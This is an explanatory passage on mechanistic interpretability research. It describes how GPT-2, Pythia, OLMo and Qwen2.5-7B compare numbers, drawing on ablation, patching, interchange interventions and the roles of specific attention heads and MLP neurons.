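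No single neuron can compute "greater than" for every start year. In the layer-10 MLP, let $a_n(s)$ be the activation of neuron $n$ for start year $s$, and let $w_n(y)$ be the amount by which one unit of activation raises the score of end year $y$. The MLP's 3,072 neurons together add

$$\sum_{n} a_n(s)\, w_n(y)$$

to the score of each end year. A different start year can make one neuron's pattern $w_n$ stronger, weaker or reversed, but it can't move a cutoff in that pattern from 32 to 57. A sum of several patterns can do this, because their proportions change with the start year. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough cutoff in the right place, and adding more makes it sharper.

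Hanna and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the MLPs' inputs and found the start years arranged in order along a curve. But removing the dimensions they found hardly changed the model's performance. When they erased all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' outputs, the probability difference fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. They thought the ordered representation might matter, but wrote that "our experiments struggle to prove this causally".

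The circuit also works for some other prompts, such as price ranges, but it sometimes runs when it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 uses the same components and wrongly predicts a start year after 32. The researchers concluded that the MLPs do something between applying a general rule and looking up memorised lists of later years, but they could not tell how much of each.

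In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tried to reduce the circuit by splitting the weights of every head and MLP in GPT-2 small into separate directions and learning which ones the greater-than task needs. They removed about 95% of the directions, and the output probabilities stayed fairly similar. However, the reduced model scored only 0.33 for exact matches, compared with 0.77 and 0.86 on two grammatical tasks. Exact match is a strict measure when many end years are acceptable, but the low score suggests that the remaining directions do not fully reproduce GPT-2's choices.

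### Choosing heads by where they attend

The GPT-2 heads attend from the end of the sentence to the start year, so a quick way to look for their counterparts in another model could be to search for that attention pattern. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested this method on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. All three models gave a valid end year for 99.6% of the prompts.

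In each model, Xu chose the five heads that attended most selectively to the start year and replaced their outputs with averages. Accuracy fell by 68.6 percentage points in Pythia, 4.6 in OLMoE and 0.6 in OLMo. Replacing the outputs of five random heads from the same layers had almost no effect in any model.

Removing the OLMo heads reduced the average gap between the scores of valid and invalid years from 5.0 to about 3. The model still chose a valid year, so accuracy alone would make the heads look irrelevant.

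In OLMoE, removing eight heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, slightly more than removing the five heads chosen for this task. Xu takes this as a sign that OLMoE builds its comparison on the previous-token heads. The evidence is weak, because the first test removed three more heads, and removing the five chosen heads lowered the margin slightly more (by 2.33, versus 2.21 for the previous-token heads).

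On another task, remembering which of two people lived in which city, the same method selected heads that lowered Pythia's accuracy. When Xu ablated the five heads with the expected attention pattern, accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token, and their output apparently interfered with the answer.

A label based on a head's attention pattern may also be wrong on other text. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous token. On 150 examples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

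So attention patterns can help find candidate heads, but they don't show whether a model depends on a head or what the head contributes. Xu did not ablate any MLPs, so the results don't show whether MLPs compare the years in these three models, as they do in GPT-2.

### One direction on a curve of numbers

A model can fail to compare two numbers even when their sizes can be read from its activations. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked several small open models questions such as "Which is larger, $5.7 \times 10^2$ or 580?" A single linear projection of one hidden layer recovered the size of numbers in both notations, with a relative error of about 2.3% on synthetic text. Yet the models ranked the same pairs correctly only 50–70% of the time.

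Finding out how a model compares numbers therefore requires interventions. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) credit *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) with finding a linear subspace that affects a model's comparisons, but point out that the earlier paper does not explain how the model compares the values there. They tried to trace the complete mechanism in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

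The prompt gives one worked example and ends with a phrase like "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". Qwen answers correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. To study the geometry, the researchers recorded its activations on 1,000 random pairs in both orders, or 2,000 ordered pairs in total. For the causal tests, they fitted directions on 128 other examples and measured the effects on another 400.

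Most of these tests are interchange interventions, a form of patching that transfers part of an activation from one run to another. Suppose that one prompt contains 99 and 61, and the other contains 12 and 61. Let $x_{\text{clean}}$ be the activation at the first number in the first run, and $x$ the activation at the same place in the second. To transfer only the part along a direction $u$ of length one, the researchers compute

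$$x' = x + \big(u \cdot (x_{\text{clean}} - x)\big)\,u.$$

If Qwen reads the size of the first number along $u$, it should now treat the first number as the larger one. It does, but it answers "12" instead of "99". Qwen evidently finds the position of the larger number and then copies the number at that position in the prompt. The researchers therefore counted an intervention as successful if Qwen named the number in the changed position. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interventions that succeeded.

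After layer 13, the activations at the first number form a curve when plotted along the first and third principal components. But transferring only the part of the activations along one direction changed the answer as predicted in 94% of the test examples, so the representation is linear in the sense that one direction is enough to control the comparison. The position along this direction rises with the number, though in uneven steps.

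The researchers found this direction with distributed alignment search, not principal component analysis. The method trains a direction to make interchange interventions succeed. With 16 training examples, the direction worked on all of them but on only 69% of new ones, so the researchers increased the number to 128. Training again from a different starting point gave almost the same direction and the same accuracy.

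However, in the appendix, transferring the whole activation at the first number, instead of only the part along $u$, succeeded in just 7% of cases. The whole activation includes the same change along $u$, so something else in it must counteract that change. One direction is therefore enough to control the answer when the rest of the activation stays the same, but Qwen's answer also depends on other information at that position.

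### Adding two numbers to form a plane

The two numbers are at different tokens, so an attention head has to bring them together. Head 14 in layer 14 attends from the second number to the first, regardless of the first number's value. Its attention therefore makes no comparison. The head copies the size of the first number and writes it along a direction $v_1$ at the second number's position. The size of the second number is already there, along another direction $v_2$. The sum is

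$$v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2),$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the scales on which Qwen stores them. Each pair of numbers becomes a point on a plane, and a straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is.

As a simplified example of the intervention, suppose that both scales are natural logarithms and the two directions are at right angles. Reading along $v_1 - v_2$ then gives $\ln y_1 - \ln y_2$, which is 0.48 for 99 and 61 and −1.63 for 12 and 61. In the prompt with 12 and 61, replacing the first coordinate with the one for 99 changes the result from −1.63 to 0.48, so Qwen should choose the first number.

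The head has to change the direction of the number it copies. At its own position, the first number lies along $u$, which is closer in direction to $v_2$ than $v_1$ is. If the head wrote the first number along $v_2$ as well, "99 and 61" would look the same as "61 and 99". In Qwen, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.08. Haiku stores the space left on a line and the length of the next word in a similar way.

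The appendix gives separate accuracies for examples in which the first number differs between the two runs and for those in which the second does:

| What the researchers transferred | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Direction $u$ at the first number, layer 13 | 94.0% | – |
| Direction $v_1$ in the output of head 14 | 46.0% | 0% |
| Direction $v_1$ after attention in layer 14 | 71.0% | – |
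| Direction $v_2$ at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 79.0% |
| The plane, after attention in layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| The whole activation after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

As a check, transferring the part along $v_1$ has no effect when only the second number differs, and transferring the part along $v_2$ has none when only the first differs. Transferring the part in the plane is nearly as effective as transferring the whole activation after the layer, although the plane has only two of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions.

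Head 14 probably carries the first number together with other heads in its layer, although it had the largest effect of any single head. Transferring $v_1$ in head 14's output succeeds less than half the time, compared with 71% when the researchers transfer everything the layer's heads have added along the same direction.

These scores count only the first digit of the answer. Scoring the whole number barely changes the results for the single directions and the plane. For the whole activation, it lowers the score from 98.5% to 11.5% when the second number differs between the two runs, because Qwen mixes digits from both. In one similar intervention at layer 13, the second number was 70 in the first run and 33 in the other, and Qwen answered "30". Intervening on the plane therefore changes the comparison more cleanly than replacing the whole activation.

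The researchers also moved the point around the plane directly, using a grid of nine values for each number. Qwen's preferred answer changed roughly at the predicted straight boundary. This is stronger evidence than a few successful swaps because it covers the whole range of numbers.

### Twelve neurons that compare

Qwen's MLPs compare the numbers in two steps, although a straight boundary on the plane would allow the comparison in one. Some neurons in layer 14 respond to particular ranges of one number or to particular combinations of both. Others compare the numbers only within a limited range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into a comparison that works across all two-digit numbers.

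In an idealised version, a local neuron's output is

$$C_i = \mathbb{I}(y_1 > y_2)\cdot \mathbb{I}(\text{the point lies in region } R_i),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. If the regions cover the plane without overlapping, exactly one of the second factors is 1, so adding all the $C_i$ gives 1 whenever the first number is larger. Qwen's neurons respond less neatly, and their regions overlap.

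Hindupur and colleagues attribute the local responses to Qwen's type of MLP, in which one part of each neuron gates another. The local stage may also improve accuracy. If the two numbers have differently shaped scales, the exact boundary between the two answers is slightly curved, and several local comparisons can follow it better than one straight line.

To find these neurons, the researchers transferred the plane and estimated how much each of the 37,888 neurons in the two MLPs then affected the answer. They ranked the neurons once for changes to the first number and once for changes to the second. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were among the top 20 in both rankings.

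They checked the selection with a patch-and-freeze test. They transferred the plane from one run to the other but kept the 12 neurons at their pre-transfer values. Far fewer interventions then succeeded, so much of the plane's effect on the answer passes through these neurons. This test is more specific than zeroing the neurons because it removes only their response to the transfer.

The layer-15 neurons write the result along a single direction, which indicates the position of the larger number. The researchers trained this direction on examples in which the first number differed. Transferring it succeeded every time on new examples of that kind, but only 65.5% of the time when the second number differed. The direction is therefore a good indicator of the answer, but it doesn't capture everything the comparison changes.

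### Three numbers

With three numbers, Qwen seems to check at each new number whether that number is the largest so far. For 30, 70 and 50, the result would be "yes" at 70 and "no" at 50. The researchers studied the geometry of this task on 1,500 triples and again used 400 held-out examples for interventions.

At the third number's position, attention heads add information about the first two numbers, and the sum occupies three directions instead of two. MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 again make local comparisons and write the result along a single direction. Qwen separately compares the first two numbers at the second number's position. In layer 20, a head at the last token attends to the position of the largest number.

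Hindupur and colleagues did not work out how that head finds the right position. They suggest that Qwen may use the most recent "yes" flag. For 30, 70 and 90, both the second and third numbers would have the flag, and the later one correctly marks 90 as the largest. If neither the second nor the third number had the flag, the first would be the answer.

The causal evidence is weaker here because interventions rarely changed Qwen's final answer enough to give a useful success rate. The researchers instead measured how far the interventions moved the scores of the candidate answers. Intervening on the flags moved those scores, as did intervening on a two-dimensional subspace in layer 20 that encodes which number is largest. At the third number's position, changing the size of the second number had little effect, which fits the idea that Qwen handles it separately.

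### How far the Qwen result extends

Hindupur and colleagues claim that the directions they found are sufficient to change Qwen's answer. They don't claim that Qwen needs these directions, and it might still compare the numbers another way if they were removed. They also acknowledge that distributed alignment search can find shortcuts, directions that control the answer in a way the model doesn't normally use. The heads and neurons they identified make this less likely, because those are parts of the model rather than products of the search. However, transferring the whole activation at the first number had a weak effect, which is still a reason for caution.

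The interventions also covered only fairly easy comparisons. Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time, so the researchers chose numbers with different first digits, more than 10 apart. On a logarithmic scale, 80 and 90 are 0.12 apart, but 89 and 90 are only 0.01 apart. Qwen also gets such close pairs right, but it may need something beyond a rough measure of size, such as a separate comparison of the digits.

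All of this evidence comes from one model and one operation, choosing the maximum. Xu's results for years give reason not to assume that other models use matching heads. Adding units may also change the mechanism. Between 3 kilometres and 500 metres, for example, 500 is the larger number but the kilometre is the larger unit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) suggests that such comparisons depend mainly on two separate differences, one between the numbers and one between the scales of the units.

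### Why "greater than" does not need a rotation

The Qwen result need not contradict the account of Haiku's boundary heads, because the two tasks require different responses. Choosing the larger number requires only a threshold, which a model can apply to positions along straight directions. A boundary head's attention has to peak at a particular distance from the end of the line, and rotating a curve makes that possible. This explanation is an inference from the two mechanisms, not a finding of either study.

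This explanation is consistent with Haiku's later decision about whether the next word fits, which also needs only a threshold and uses nearly straight representations. But the type of response can't be the whole explanation, because some layer-14 neurons in Qwen have a peaked response, activating when the two numbers are close together, even though they read from a flat plane. MLPs can produce such a peak by combining two thresholds.

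Qwen2.5's head copies the first number regardless of its value, and the MLPs then compare the two numbers. A boundary head instead compares the quantities in its QK map before it copies anything, so it can't use an MLP to shape the result.

A possible test is to give Qwen a task that needs a peak, such as finding the number in a list that is exactly 5 less than a given number. If Qwen used a head whose attention depended on the difference by aligning two curves at an offset of 5, the same model would be using both methods. If it again copied the numbers and left the comparison to its MLPs, the need for a peak would not be enough to explain why Haiku uses a rotation.
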